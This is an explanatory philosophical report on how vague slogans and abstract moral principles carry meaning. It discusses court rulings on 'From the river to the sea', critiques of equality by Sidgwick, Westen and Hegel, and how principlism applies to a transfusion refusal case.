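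This explains why the reply can offend even though it is true. Barnes considers the objection that hostile listeners, who don't accept the protesters' authority, might respond better to an impersonal argument, but replies that these listeners also tend to dismiss arguments about racism, so protesters may gain little by switching. Content still matters, because whoever receives a demand has to know what would satisfy it, and Barnes agrees that people should debate the movement's policy proposals.

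Cherry thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to outsiders. Slogans such as "Black is beautiful" and "Black lives matter" express the value of a group and are primarily for the people who use them. They can remind users of their own worth and encourage them to act, whether or not anyone else understands. A three-word slogan is bound to leave things out, so some people will always misunderstand it, and users who worry too much about this may forget how the slogan helps them.

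Garza's message to other Black people fits this account well, but a march on a police station fits less well because the marchers usually want something from people who don't share their views.

### Exceptions and degrees

The wording of some slogans leaves room for disagreement even when everyone has the same question in mind. In "Believe women", "women" is a bare plural, a plural noun with no "all", "some" or "the" in front of it. Glass notes that sentences with bare plurals often allow exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, while "All birds fly" is false. If "Believe women" works the same way, people can follow it and still disbelieve a woman whose story the evidence contradicts. "Believe all women" rules this out, and Glass observes that people who mock the slogan prefer that version.

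A bare plural doesn't indicate how many exceptions there can be. If an official receives 50 reports of assault and rejects two after investigating them, that seems compatible with believing women. Rejecting 25 probably wouldn't be, but the slogan doesn't specify a cutoff between two and 25.

"Believe" is flexible too, since people can believe something firmly or tentatively. Glass cites Renée Bolinger for an interpretation common among supporters, that people should take a woman's report of assault seriously as evidence and investigate it. Glass cites Kimberly Ferzan for the interpretation common among people who question the slogan, that people should accept such reports uncritically as true. Allowing exceptions doesn't settle this dispute. Even if both sides agreed about the two rejected reports, they would disagree about the official's duty in the other 48 cases. Under the first interpretation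 the official should investigate each report, while under the second the official should accept each one from the start.

The supporters' interpretation is more reasonable as advice, but it uses "believe" a little loosely. A detective can take a report seriously without yet believing it. Supporters could answer that the slogan is a response to people who start out disbelieving, and that "believe" is a natural word for giving someone initial trust.

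"Defund the police" leaves open how large the cut should be. A city that spends $100 million a year on its police could cut this to $90 million or to nothing. Glass compares "defund" with "cool". Soup that cools *for* five minutes only has to get cooler, while soup that cools *in* five minutes has to reach some particular temperature. Similarly, "defund" can mean reducing a budget or eliminating it.

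The prefix in "defund the police" doesn't settle whether the police should lose all their money or only some of it. If "defund" is like "debone", it should mean taking out all the money, because a cook who removes a tenth of the bones hasn't deboned the fish. But "de-" can also reverse an action, as in "depopulate", and a process can be partly reversed. The slogan also doesn't specify where the money should go. A marcher who wants $10 million moved from the police to social services can carry the same banner as one who wants to abolish the police.

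### Who decides what a slogan means?

A person who carries an "All Lives Matter" sign today can't make it express support just by meaning well. So a speaker's intention doesn't fully determine what a slogan conveys. The movement that uses it, the audience that hears it and the history of its use may also influence its meaning, sometimes in conflicting ways.

"From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" is a hard case because all four seem to matter. The river is the Jordan, the sea is the Mediterranean, and the land between them includes Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Some people use the phrase to call for equal rights in a single state, for two states or for an end to Israeli occupation. Others use it to call for the destruction of Israel and the removal of its Jewish population. The phrase is older than Hamas, the group that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, but Hamas used it in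 its 2017 charter. Israel's Likud party used similar words in its 1977 platform, which promised that there would be only Israeli sovereignty between the sea and the Jordan.

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner, about what to remove. In *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), it considered three uses of the phrase. One was a comment with hashtags and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another was an image of watermelon slices, a symbol of solidarity with Palestinians, spelling out the words. The image had about 8 million views, and 937 users reported it. The third was a Canadian organisation's statement in support of Palestinians of all faiths. The board unanimously found that none of them broke Meta's rules.

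They disagreed about what Meta should do when the rest of a post doesn't make the phrase's meaning clear. The majority held that the phrase has no single meaning and can't by itself count as a call for violence or support for Hamas, and that removing it by default would suppress a great deal of legitimate political speech. A minority thought the attacks had changed the context so much that Meta should presume the phrase glorifies Hamas unless there are clear signs to the contrary. The majority would therefore leave up a post containing only the phrase, while the minority would remove it.

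The Oversight Board also commissioned research on how people used the phrase. The researchers found people using it to discuss the suffering in Gaza, call for a ceasefire and support Palestinian rights. They found no posts that explicitly called for killing Jews, but Meta would probably have already removed such posts, so the research can't show how often people write them.

In Germany, the same uncertainty can lead to a criminal conviction. The Interior Ministry classified the phrase as a Hamas symbol in November 2023, and section 86a of the criminal code forbids the public use of such symbols. Kolter (2024), in *Appeal filed against Berlin court verdict*, explains that judges have treated the phrase as either a statement or a symbol.

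If the slogan is a statement, the German constitution's protection of free expression requires judges to look for a lawful interpretation. They may convict only if the context rules one out or makes it far-fetched. A Berlin court convicted a woman who had chanted the slogan on 11 October 2023 because, the court held, no peaceful interpretation was possible four days after the attacks. A higher court acquitted her in March 2026, as the activist site The Left Berlin reported in *“From the River to the Sea” defendant acquitted* (2026). That month, Germany's Federal Administrative Court applied a similar principle in a disciplinary case over a soldier's Instagram post (*Freispruch wegen fehlerhafter Interpretation eines Instagram-Posts*, 2026). It acquitted the soldier because judges must give convincing reasons for excluding other interpretations of an ambiguous remark before they hold the damaging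 one against someone.

Courts treat a symbol such as the swastika differently, and don't ask what the person displaying it was trying to say. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice held that a version of the Celtic cross could be the symbol of a banned far-right party, even though other people used it innocently, because the party had adopted it through constant use. In November 2024 the Berlin Regional Court applied the same reasoning to "From the river to the sea". It imposed a fine of 1,300 euros on a woman, whose Instagram profile was called "Hamas Lounge", for sharing the slogan twice and for an approving post about Hamas's armed wing.

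The Mannheim Regional Court had rejected this approach in May 2024. It pointed out that the charter calls for the liberation of Palestine "from the river to the sea", which differs from the wording of the chant, and that the Arabic text says "from its river to its sea". The criminal lawyer Kai Ambos found the Mannheim decision convincing and criticised the ministry and the security authorities over freedom of expression.

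Several later rulings reached the opposite conclusion. The higher regional court in Düsseldorf (*OLG Düsseldorf*, 2025), the Berlin Regional Court again (*Landgericht Berlin I*, 2025) and Berlin's highest criminal court (*Kammergericht Berlin*, 2026) all held that Hamas had made the English slogan one of its symbols by adopting it in 2017. The Kammergericht overturned the acquittal of a man who had chanted the slogan at a demonstration called "No Weapons for Israel" and ordered a new trial. The lower court had acquitted him because it thought that the slogan wasn't a symbol, that free expression protected its use in an ambiguous context, and that he lacked criminal intent.

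The law remained unsettled in 2026. That March, members of the Left party called the case law inconsistent in a parliamentary question, *Strafrechtliche Verfolgung von Wortfolgen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). In November a Düsseldorf court tried Ahmad Othman over the slogan. The left-wing newspaper Unsere Zeit covered the trial in *Närrische „Düsseldorfer Linie“ wird exekutiert* (2026) and reported his conviction on the 27th in *Richterin erntet Jubel von Rechtsradikalen* (2026). Swiss prosecutors declined to pursue complaints about the same words, and Mengel and Rottenberg (2024) criticise that decision in *«From the River to the Sea...», «Intifada bis zum Sieg»*.

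It would be strange if a terrorist group could change what everyone else means by a phrase just by adopting it. Hamas couldn't change what people mean by "Ceasefire now" by printing it in a charter. But the judges don't need to assume that adoption changes meaning. The Düsseldorf court said that the law exists to keep these symbols out of public life, and the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2025), which upheld a ban on the phrase at a rally, acknowledged that people also use it innocently. In Solum's terms, these courts were constructing a legal rule. A person could think that the courts applied the law correctly and still believe that most of the marchers were calling for equal rights.

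The audience's reaction doesn't determine what the marchers mean either, though they have reason to consider it. The Oversight Board accepted that Jewish listeners may hear "From the river to the sea" as a defence of the October attacks. Anyone who thinks critics were wrong to hear "only" in "Black lives matter" should hesitate to let listeners decide what this slogan means. But the cases differ, because mostly opponents took "Black lives matter" to exclude other people, whereas some users of "From the river to the sea" do want to destroy Israel. A listener who fears that a stranger using the phrase might be one of them isn't making the same mistake as Giuliani.

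German courts have split over unclear cases much as the Oversight Board did. Kolter reports that the Mannheim court and the higher administrative court in Hesse would punish people for using the phrase only if they showed a clear connection to Hamas's ideology. The higher administrative courts in Bremen and Baden-Württemberg would excuse them only if there were exceptional signs that they had no such connection. A protester who held up the phrase on a plain placard and said nothing else would be innocent under the first rule and guilty under the second.

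## The charge that the most abstract principles say nothing

Some critics suspect that the most respected principles in ethics say nothing, and that nearly everyone accepts "Give people what is theirs" and "Treat like cases alike" because they make no claim anyone could reject. A judge deciding what a placard means, by contrast, assumes that its owner was saying something.

The verdicts that a principle is empty, incomplete or formal are easy to confuse. Suppose a new teacher asks how to mark essays. "Give each essay the mark it ought to get" is empty, because the teacher must work out what each essay ought to get before following it. "Mark essays on their argument" is incomplete, because it rules out marking on handwriting but doesn't settle how a bold thesis with a weak defence compares with a dull thesis and a strong one. ("Share the doses equally" was incomplete in the same way, since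 it ruled out sending all 40 to one village.) "If two essays get different marks, be ready to point to a difference between the essays, not just between the pupils" is formal, because it doesn't mention anything that makes an essay good. It still constrains the teacher, who would break it by raising a pupil's mark out of favouritism.

### Sidgwick's sham axioms

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, warned readers against "sham-axioms", principles that seem certain only because they are close to tautologies. One of his examples is an old definition of justice, "give every man his own". His argument runs roughly as follows:

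1. The definition seems plainly correct.
2. "His own" can only mean what it is right that he should have.
3. So the definition amounts to "It is right to give every man what it is right that he should have."
4. People who disagree completely about who should have what can all accept that.

The definition therefore can't help them settle their disagreement. Sidgwick found the same fault in "It is right to act rationally", since acting rationally turns out to mean doing what we see to be right. The Stoics reasoned in a longer circle, teaching that we should live according to nature, that nature puts reason in charge of human beings, and that reason directs us to live according to nature. Sidgwick thought such Greek formulas made sense only as "definitions of the problem to be solved".

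The second premise is the easiest to attack. A lawyer could define "his own" as whatever the law assigns to a person. The maxim would then have plenty of content, and it would have required Huckleberry Finn to send Jim back to Miss Watson. But many people who had found the maxim obvious would reject it under this definition. So Sidgwick is wrong if he means that the maxim can only be read as empty, but he seems right that it is empty in the sense everyone accepts.

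Aristotle's doctrine that good conduct lies between different kinds of bad conduct is not empty, since anyone who thinks a soldier can never be too bold has to deny it. But it is incomplete because, as Sidgwick complains, it at best indicates the whereabouts of virtue without giving a method for finding it.

Sidgwick also had a wider complaint about ordinary moral rules, which Hurka examines in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*. For Sidgwick, a genuinely self-evident principle has clear terms, still seems self-evident after careful reflection, is consistent with other such principles, and is generally accepted. "You ought to keep your promises" is generally accepted only while it is too vague to settle hard cases. People who accept it disagree about whether a promise still binds you if circumstances have changed radically and the person you made it to has died, and so can't release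 you. Similarly, people agree that we owe gratitude to those who help us, but not on whether the debt depends on the size of the benefit or the effort behind it. They may disagree, for example, about whether you owe more to a neighbour who spent a whole weekend trying and failing to mend your roof or to an acquaintance who found you a job with one phone call.

"Keep your promises" clearly forbids breaking a promise on a whim, so rules like it aren't sham axioms. They are incomplete, though Hurka thinks Sidgwick partly misunderstood how. Sidgwick treated a conflict between two rules as a contradiction, so at least one of them had to be wrong. The later philosopher W. D. Ross held that such rules state duties *other things equal*. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across the victims of an accident, you have a duty to keep the promise and a stronger duty to help. Both rules are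 true, and you may owe your friend compensation afterwards. Hurka accepts that each rule's vague boundaries are still a serious problem for anyone who claims to find moral truths self-evident.

Hurka then makes the same charge against Sidgwick's own axioms. According to the axiom of benevolence, each of us is bound to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or achieve. If this holds only when other things are equal, Immanuel Kant could accept most of it, and Sidgwick does cite Kant in support. But it doesn't follow that we should always do whatever produces the most good. If the axiom holds all things considered, that does follow, but so does the conclusion that we may kill one innocent person whenever this would benefit others slightly more. Kant and many others would have rejected that. Hurka concludes that Sidgwick relied on the weak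 reading when claiming agreement and on the strong one when drawing conclusions.

A defender of Sidgwick could try a narrower reading, on which we should aim at everyone's good and not only our own, insofar as we promote good at all. This has content, because it excludes favouring ourselves, and Kant might have agreed with it. But it leaves open whether there are things we must never do for the sake of the general good, so Sidgwick would need a further argument to reach utilitarianism. Hurka makes a similar point about another possible defence, which adds that no other principle is self-evident. Sidgwick's case for that addition takes eleven chapters, so the conclusion could hardly be self-evident.

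Sidgwick saw that his axiom "One ought to aim at one's own good" risked being a tautology, because he thought "good" could be analysed as "what one ought to aim at". So he added that we shouldn't care more about one moment of our lives than another merely because it comes earlier or later. People can and do reject this. Derek Parfit imagines that you have temporarily lost your memory and either went through a long and agonising operation yesterday or still face a brief and milder one later today. You would probably hope that the long one was already behind you, and Parfit thinks this is reasonable. If he is right, Sidgwick's principle has a counterexample, which a tautology couldn't have.

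Sidgwick's axiom of justice is formal. If an act is right for me but not for you, our cases must differ in some way besides our being different people. I therefore can't just say "It's all right when I do it" without pointing to such a difference. But this constraint is easy to get around, as an example in Waldron (1991), *The Substance of Equality*, suggests. The only redhead at a party demands a double helping of cake because redheads should always get more. He has named a difference, so to challenge him we have to ask whether he would say the same if everyone else had red hair and he didn't.

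### Westen on treating like cases alike

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle that likes should be treated alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982), restates the argument in steps that come to this:

1. No two people are alike in every respect, and any two are alike in some respect, so "people who are alike" must mean people who are alike in the respects that matter morally.
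2. Observation alone can't show which respects matter. We need a moral rule that specifies how to treat people with certain characteristics.
3. Once we have this rule, it already determines how to treat each person.
4. So the principle adds nothing. It requires only that people whom a rule entitles to the same treatment should get the treatment to which the rule entitles them.

Suppose a bus company lets everyone over 65 travel free. Ann is 70 and Bill is 68, so the rule entitles each of them to a free journey. A driver who lets them both on free has already treated them alike, and an extra instruction to treat them alike would not require anything more.

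Westen thought that talk of equality was also confusing, and recommended giving it up. Waldron, who criticises Westen's later book on the subject, agrees that the word often hides what people are arguing about. If the police break up black citizens' demonstrations but leave white citizens' alone, the black demonstrators may say that they want equal treatment. But they wouldn't be satisfied if the police broke up everyone's demonstrations, because they want the right to demonstrate.

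In *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, the legal scholar Christopher Peters (2000) gives a similar example based on a case that reached the US Supreme Court. A southern city runs swimming pools for white people only. When a court orders it to stop, it closes the pools rather than let black residents in. Nobody can swim, so nobody is worse off than anyone else in that respect. Five justices found the closure acceptable. Peters thinks the city has still wronged its black residents by denying them a benefit because of their race. A rule against deciding by race explains that wrong better than a demand for equal outcomes does.

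#### The replies

Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) responds that Westen has proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. In this report's terms, Westen has shown that the principle is incomplete and concluded that it is empty. Chemerinsky adds that we learn only from equality that it matters when people are treated differently.

One version of the principle of equality is a presumption that people should be treated alike unless there is a reason not to. Waldron tests the idea on four children in a wrecked playroom. The evidence shows that three of them are guilty but is unclear about the fourth. A parent who presumed equality would send all four to bed without tea, while one who presumed innocence would spare the fourth. So a presumption of equality isn't empty, because it gives an answer that a sensible parent might reject. For the same reason, it can't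 follow from a tautology about like cases, and its defenders have to argue for it separately.

D'Amato, in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* (1983), agrees that Westen has usefully cleared away a good deal of rhetoric about equal protection. But Westen claims that his argument is logically tight, so a single counterexample would refute that claim, and D'Amato offers a hypothetical case from a constitutional law class.

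Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, replied to both critics that equality is empty because of what the word means, and used "all men are created equal" as an illustration. Things are equal only by some standard, as with the villages' shares. Waldron, explaining Westen's book, adds that the precision of measurement also matters: objects of 15.71 and 16.01 ounces differ on a scientific balance, but a grocer's scale will show a pound for each. The claim in the Declaration of Independence likewise needs a standard by which all men are equal. This is a good account of the word, but it doesn't answer Chemerinsky, who already accepts that equality needs something else to supplement it.

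Burton attacks the third premise because rules don't determine their own application either. Suppose a state makes it a crime to hang the Governor in effigy, and a protester appeals to the First Amendment, which protects "the freedom of speech". A judge has to decide whether hanging an effigy is more like making a speech against the Governor or more like an unprotected activity. Logic alone won't settle this, and it isn't enough that hanging an effigy expresses a political opinion, because hanging the actual Governor would too. Burton concludes that judges apply rules by comparing cases, and so rely on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. By Westen's standard, rules are then as empty as equality, and if we gave up both, we could hardly argue about law or morals.

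Burton is right that a principle isn't empty merely because it can't be applied on its own. Otherwise, most general rules would be empty. But this doesn't show that equality adds anything where a rule is already clear, as in the example of the free bus journeys. Even in the case of the effigy, someone has to decide which similarities matter, and Westen could call that decision another rule.

### Does one person's treatment give another a claim?

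Westen's argument would fail if the fact that one person had received a certain treatment were itself a reason to treat anyone in the same situation the same way. In a 1997 article, Peters agreed with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but found that a second principle, which holds that such a reason exists, is not. Peters argued that this second principle either gives no independent reason or contradicts itself.

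Peters later tested it on two children, Emily and Andy, who have equal claims to dessert. Their parent gives Emily chocolate cake, then decides this was a mistake because the cake is bad for her. Andy finishes his peas and asks for cake too. The parent may have good reasons to say yes, such as keeping the peace or seeming fair, but these reasons concern the consequences.

To remove them, suppose that Emily ate early and left for drama club before Andy got home from soccer practice, and that neither will ever find out what the other had. Is there still some reason, however small, to give Andy cake? Peters suspects many people will feel there is, but thinks they are mistaken.

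According to Peters, Kent Greenawalt argues that people, at least in Western cultures, have a fairly deep feeling that they shouldn't be treated worse than their equals, and that good decision-makers should yield to it to some degree. Peters replies that this reason is based on consequences after all. Yielding also has a drawback, since giving in to Andy may teach him that he was right to complain. Greenawalt limits the proposal to cases in which the person who gets less will know about it, so it doesn't apply to the secret cake.

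The principle looks worse when the first person received something bad. Suppose a court wrongly fines Carl for parking in a legal space, and Dora has parked in the same space. Hardly anyone would think Carl's fine gives the court even a weak reason to fine Dora. But if likeness and earlier treatment were enough to create a reason, they would create one here. A defender could limit the principle to benefits, but would have to justify that limit by something more than likeness, so Peters seems right about the cake.

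Equality is harder to do without when people are competing for something they can't divide. In one example, eleven people survive a shipwreck, and the lifeboat holds ten. Peters and another legal scholar, Kenneth Simons, agree that the survivors should draw lots so that each has a 10/11 chance of a place. Simons thinks this shows that equality matters. Peters replies that each survivor is entitled to that chance individually, because the same considerations apply to each.

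Suppose instead that the survivors guarantee the captain a place and draw lots for the other nine places. The captain is then certain to live, the other ten people each have a 9/10 chance, and the boat is just as full. Peters can object that the captain's advantage must rest on some irrelevant consideration. But that objection seems to assume that a difference in treatment needs a reason, which is close to what Chemerinsky said equality contributes. Equality here is a formal constraint, much like Sidgwick's axiom of justice. It rules out favouring the captain without a reason, though it doesn't specify what would justify doing so.

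### Equal concern

Waldron thinks Westen overlooked a deeper use of the word. Westen's advice is to stop arguing about equality and choose the right rule, but we still need some basis for choosing it. Waldron's example is Israel's distribution of gas masks during Iraqi missile attacks. The government gave masks to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, where some missiles had landed, and explained that there weren't enough. It could have used other rules:

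- **Citizens first.** People without citizenship get no masks and no other benefit from the distribution.
- **Rescue workers first.** Everyone who goes without a mask at least has a better chance of rescue.
- **The most vulnerable first.** In Waldron's illustration, people with a sealed room have a 10 percent chance of harm in an attack, and people without one have a 50 percent chance. Masks would bring the second figure down to nearly 10 percent.

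Waldron argues that a government must show equal concern for everyone it governs, and that this excludes the first rule, which denies help to people without citizenship. A supporter of that rule might claim to have considered everyone's interests, but this would mean only going down a list of names and deciding not to help each person without citizenship. The principle of equal concern therefore has some content, although it doesn't settle the choice between rescue workers and the most vulnerable, and Waldron accepts that philosophers disagree about what it requires.

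Westen replies, following Joseph Raz, that the word "equal" is redundant, because the principle is just that everyone has a right to concern and respect. Waldron agrees that we could drop the word but sees little point, since people have used it to deny that some human beings count for more than others. In 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that the well-being of countless Chinese and black people, and perhaps their existence, would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white men could live a higher life. Rashdall recognised that nobody could defend this on a principle of equal consideration alone. He understood the principle and was willing to override it, which would make no sense if it were a tautology. Whether we call it a principle of equality or of universal concern matters much less.

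### Hegel's objection to Kant

Kant's moral philosophy begins with a test that seems to need no outside standard. Before acting, you ask whether you could will that everyone acted on your maxim, the principle behind your action. In Kant's example, a man who left a deposit with you has died, and there is no record of it. Your maxim is to increase your wealth by every safe means. If everyone kept unrecorded deposits, Kant says, "there would be no deposits at all". You can't will your maxim as a universal law, so you must return the money.

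G. W. F. Hegel thought that this proved nothing. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, discusses his objection, which philosophers call the empty formalism objection. Applied to the deposit, it goes like this:

1. Kant's test asks only whether a maxim leads to a contradiction when everyone adopts it.
2. There is no contradiction in a world without deposits, or even without property.
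3. So keeping the deposit contradicts something only if we already assume that deposits or property ought to exist.
4. The test doesn't supply that assumption.

So the test alone can't produce a duty to return the money. Freyenhagen separates three claims in Hegel's text: that we can't derive duties from the bare idea of duty, that the test can't check duties we bring to it from elsewhere, and that immoral acts can pass it.

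Kantians reject the third premise. You already rely on deposits, whether or not you think they are good, since you have the money only because someone was willing to leave it with you. Your plan depends on this practice, which couldn't exist if everyone had the same plan. The contradiction is therefore within what you want, and it doesn't depend on the merits of property.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that the test catches people who rely on a practice while making an exception of themselves. Freyenhagen points out that breaking an institution's rules isn't always wrong. Rosa Parks, for example, opposed a segregation rule in the American South that kept black passengers out of the front seats of buses. If her maxim had been always to sit at the front, it would have failed the test, because the front seats can't hold everyone. But a maxim of sitting at the back would fail for the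 same reason, so the example mainly shows how much the result depends on the maxim's wording.

Kantians would say that Parks's real maxim was to oppose unjust institutions by permissible means. That maxim passes the universalizability test, but Parks would still need to know whether sitting at the front was a permissible means. Kantians also need a way to choose the correct description without already knowing which acts are wrong.

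The opposite problem is that a person can word a maxim so narrowly that it passes the test. Freyenhagen imagines the footballer Eric Cantona, whom a fan insulted at a match in 1995, adopting the maxim that a French player with his shirt number, insulted by that fan on that date, will kick the matter at a certain point in space. If everyone adopted this maxim, only one kick would follow, and no institution would suffer. Kantians answer that a maxim has to be general and sincere. Cantona would presumably also have kicked the fan on another date or in another seat, so this wasn't the principle he was acting on. Freyenhagen accepts this point but objects that kicking the fan would be wrong even if someone sincerely held such a maxim, and the test would fail to identify why.

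The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman concedes that people must first learn to notice which features of a situation matter morally. Freyenhagen thinks this is a large concession. If we need a decent upbringing to use Kant's test properly, the test is less able to correct the morality we grew up with, and Kant can no longer claim that anyone can easily see what duty requires.

Another of Kant's formulas, however, requires us to treat humanity always as an end in itself, never merely as a means. Kantians argue that this requirement follows from the idea of a good will. They also argue that it yields duties of respect and assistance when combined with some general facts about human beings, such as that they are vulnerable and need help. Hegelians object that these duties are too general to guide anyone. What counts as respect in twelfth-century Japan may not count as respect in modern Sweden,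 and a duty to help the needy may require something different where the state already taxes people for that purpose.

That objection shows at most that the formula is incomplete. An empty principle couldn't have helped Hegel himself criticise ancient slavery, yet Karl Ameriks, whom Freyenhagen quotes, notes that Hegel relied on respect for human beings as ends when he did so.

Freyenhagen awards the Hegelians a "split decision points victory", largely because Kantians have given up Kant's confidence that everyone can reason their way to their duties unaided. This seems a fair judgment of Kant's hopes, but it doesn't show that the test of universal law is empty. If you hold a dead friend's deposit, the test forbids you to keep it while counting on other people to return yours, though it doesn't settle whether the money should go to your friend's widow or to the brother named in an old will.

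## Getting from an abstract principle to a verdict

A principle can have real content and still leave people without an answer when they need one. Doctors face this problem when they apply "respect autonomy", one of four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The others are beneficence (helping patients), nonmaleficence (not harming them) and justice. According to Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, their theory is the most widely followed of its kind in medical ethics.

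Suppose Ruth, a Jehovah's Witness, signed a form four years ago refusing blood transfusions even if she would die without one. Her doctor had explained the risks, and nobody else was in the room. Now she is unconscious in hospital after a road accident. She has a 90 percent chance of surviving with a transfusion and a 20 percent chance without one. Her sister tells the surgeon that Ruth stopped going to services last year, and said a month ago that she was "no longer sure about blood".

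"Respect autonomy" forbids the surgeon to ignore the form just because he finds her religion silly. But it doesn't settle whether he should give her blood, partly because its terms need interpreting. *The principle of respect for autonomy* lists self-governance, privacy, individual choice and freedom of the will among the things people have meant by "autonomy". Holly Smith points out in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* that nobody can use a principle against killing persons to decide about abortion if the principle leaves open whether a fetus is a person.

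The surgeon could also satisfy the principle in many ways. If Ruth were awake, he could explain the risks himself, ask her own doctor to do it, or give her a day to think. The principle may conflict with others, as it does here if beneficence favours a transfusion. And it has unwritten exceptions, since hardly anyone who accepts it thinks doctors should obey a forged form.

### Counting the readings

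Interpretation alone leaves a surprising number of possibilities. The five questions below about "respect autonomy" bear on Ruth's treatment, and a reasonable doctor might give any of the three answers listed for each.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which refusals count as autonomous? | Any by a competent adult; only informed ones; only informed ones made free of pressure |
| How explicit must a refusal be? | It mentions blood; it mentions the risk of death; it mentions this kind of emergency |
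| How can a patient withdraw it? | In writing; by telling a doctor; by telling anyone |
| How strong must the evidence of withdrawal be? | Enough for serious doubt; more likely than not; near certainty |
| What else does respect require? | Nothing; explaining the options; explaining them and helping the patient carry out her choice |

The answers to the five questions can be combined in any way, so there are 3⁵ = 243 readings. A surgeon who held any of them could sincerely claim to respect autonomy.

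In practice, nobody starts with all 243 readings, because doctors already accept other rules and duties that exclude some of them. Suppose the law where Ruth lives recognises a refusal if it mentions the risk of death, and lets patients withdraw it by telling anyone. That answers two of the questions and leaves 27 readings. The hospital already treats uninformed decisions as invalid, which rules out one answer about which refusals count and leaves 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. According to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, Beauchamp and Childress also think that doctors have a positive duty to inform patients and support their decisions. If the hospital agrees, that rules out "nothing" as an answer to the last question and leaves 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. In *Rules, practices and principles*, Hardman and Hutchinson argue more generally that principles get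 their sense from the practices around them.

These twelve readings yield only two verdicts. Ruth was informed and under no pressure, so her refusal counts under both remaining answers to the first question. The last question concerns how the staff should treat her whatever they decide about blood. The verdict therefore depends on the evidence that she has changed her mind. Suppose that after hearing the sister, the surgeon thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ruth still refuses blood. He may transfuse if serious doubt is enough to set the form aside, but not if he needs more than that. Four readings allow the transfusion and eight forbid it.

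The totals shouldn't be treated as votes, since anyone could change them by dividing the answers more finely. Narrowing the 243 to a short list also depends on commitments that the people involved share. An elder from Ruth's congregation might arrive at a different short list.

### Deduction

The simplest way to reach a verdict is to deduce it:

1. Doctors must follow every informed refusal that a competent adult has made and not withdrawn.
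2. Ruth made an informed refusal as a competent adult and has not withdrawn it.
3. So the surgeon must follow her refusal.

The argument is valid, but the second premise assumes an answer to the question the sister raised. More rules wouldn't entirely remove this difficulty. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, explains Kant's view that applying a rule takes a talent that people can practise but not learn from instructions. A doctor may know what typhoid is and still fail to recognise it in a patient. If he needed a rule for recognising it, he would need another rule for applying that one, and so on.

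The first premise creates a separate problem because it allows no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls such principles absolute. If the hospital also holds that doctors must save a life whenever they can, the two principles contradict each other when a fully informed patient refuses life-saving treatment, and one of them has to change.

A theory with only one principle avoids such contradictions, but its followers may be no better able to use it. Smith takes up Eugene Bales's observation that someone with no idea what the consequences of her options would be can still deduce from utilitarianism that she should "Perform the act that would maximize utility," even though she doesn't know which act that is.

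### Weighing

W. D. Ross avoided such contradictions because his duties hold only when other things are equal. In Furlan's summary, he recognised duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return kindnesses, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid doing harm. He called these *prima facie* duties, but many philosophers now prefer *pro tanto*, "as far as it goes", because Ross's term misleadingly suggests that a duty may turn out not to exist on a closer look.

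What someone actually ought to do depends on all these duties together, and Ross offered no formula for combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) quotes him on their relative strength: "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down".

It is easy to see why if we try to do the sum for Ruth. Let *W* be how bad it would be to transfuse her against her will, and *D* how bad it would be to let her die when she would have accepted blood. There is a 60 percent chance that she still refuses, and withholding blood lowers her chance of survival by 70 percentage points. So:

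- Expected wrong in transfusing: 0.6 × *W*
- Expected wrong in withholding blood: 0.4 × 0.7 × *D* = 0.28*D*

The surgeon should transfuse if 0.28*D* is greater than 0.6*W*, which means that *D* must be more than about 2.1 times *W*. If he thinks the death would be three times as bad as the violation, he should give her blood, and if he thinks it would be twice as bad, he shouldn't. Nothing in the four principles supplies this ratio. (The sum also assumes that her death would involve no wrong at all if she still refuses blood, which some doctors would dispute.)

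The philosopher Henry Richardson, whom Furlan quotes, criticizes intuitive weighing for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding." Some philosophers try to remove the arbitrariness by ranking the principles in advance. For example, Raanan Gillon ranks respect for autonomy first, according to *Principlism, medical individualism, and health promotion in resource-poor countries*. But that ranking wouldn't help Ruth's surgeon much, since he is unsure what respect for her autonomy requires.

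*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) replies that people who weigh considerations can give reasons. Suppose a child will die without a safe and easy treatment, and the parents refuse it on religious grounds. A doctor who overrules them can point out that the harm is extreme, the risks are minor, and parents have a responsibility to protect their children. Anyone who hears these reasons can also work out what would change the verdict, such as a more dangerous treatment or a smaller benefit.

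This answers the charge that weighing is only a feeling, but two surgeons could accept the same reasons and still disagree about the ratio. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) attributes the problem to the lack of a theory of what is good for people. Beneficence can't have a definite weight in Ruth's case until someone decides how good a longer life would be for her if she lived it believing she had broken God's law.

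The encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning raises a different doubt, that talk of weight may not explain anything. People who say the duty to help accident victims is stronger than the duty to keep an appointment may only be restating their conclusion that one should stop and help.

### Specification

Richardson, who wrote that entry, thinks that people can often make progress by making their principles more specific. He doesn't count every more detailed rule as a specification. As Furlan sets out the conditions, a norm *p* specifies a norm *q* if:

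1. Whatever satisfies *p* also satisfies *q*, when we read both as if they had no exceptions.
2. *p* adds substantive detail about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom, and doesn't just rearrange *q*'s logical form or create an exception.
3. The added detail is relevant to *q*.

"Share the doses equally per patient" specifies "Share the doses equally". "Share the doses equally or sell them" doesn't, because someone could satisfy it by selling the doses. "Share the doses equally while wearing a hat" meets the first condition but fails the third.

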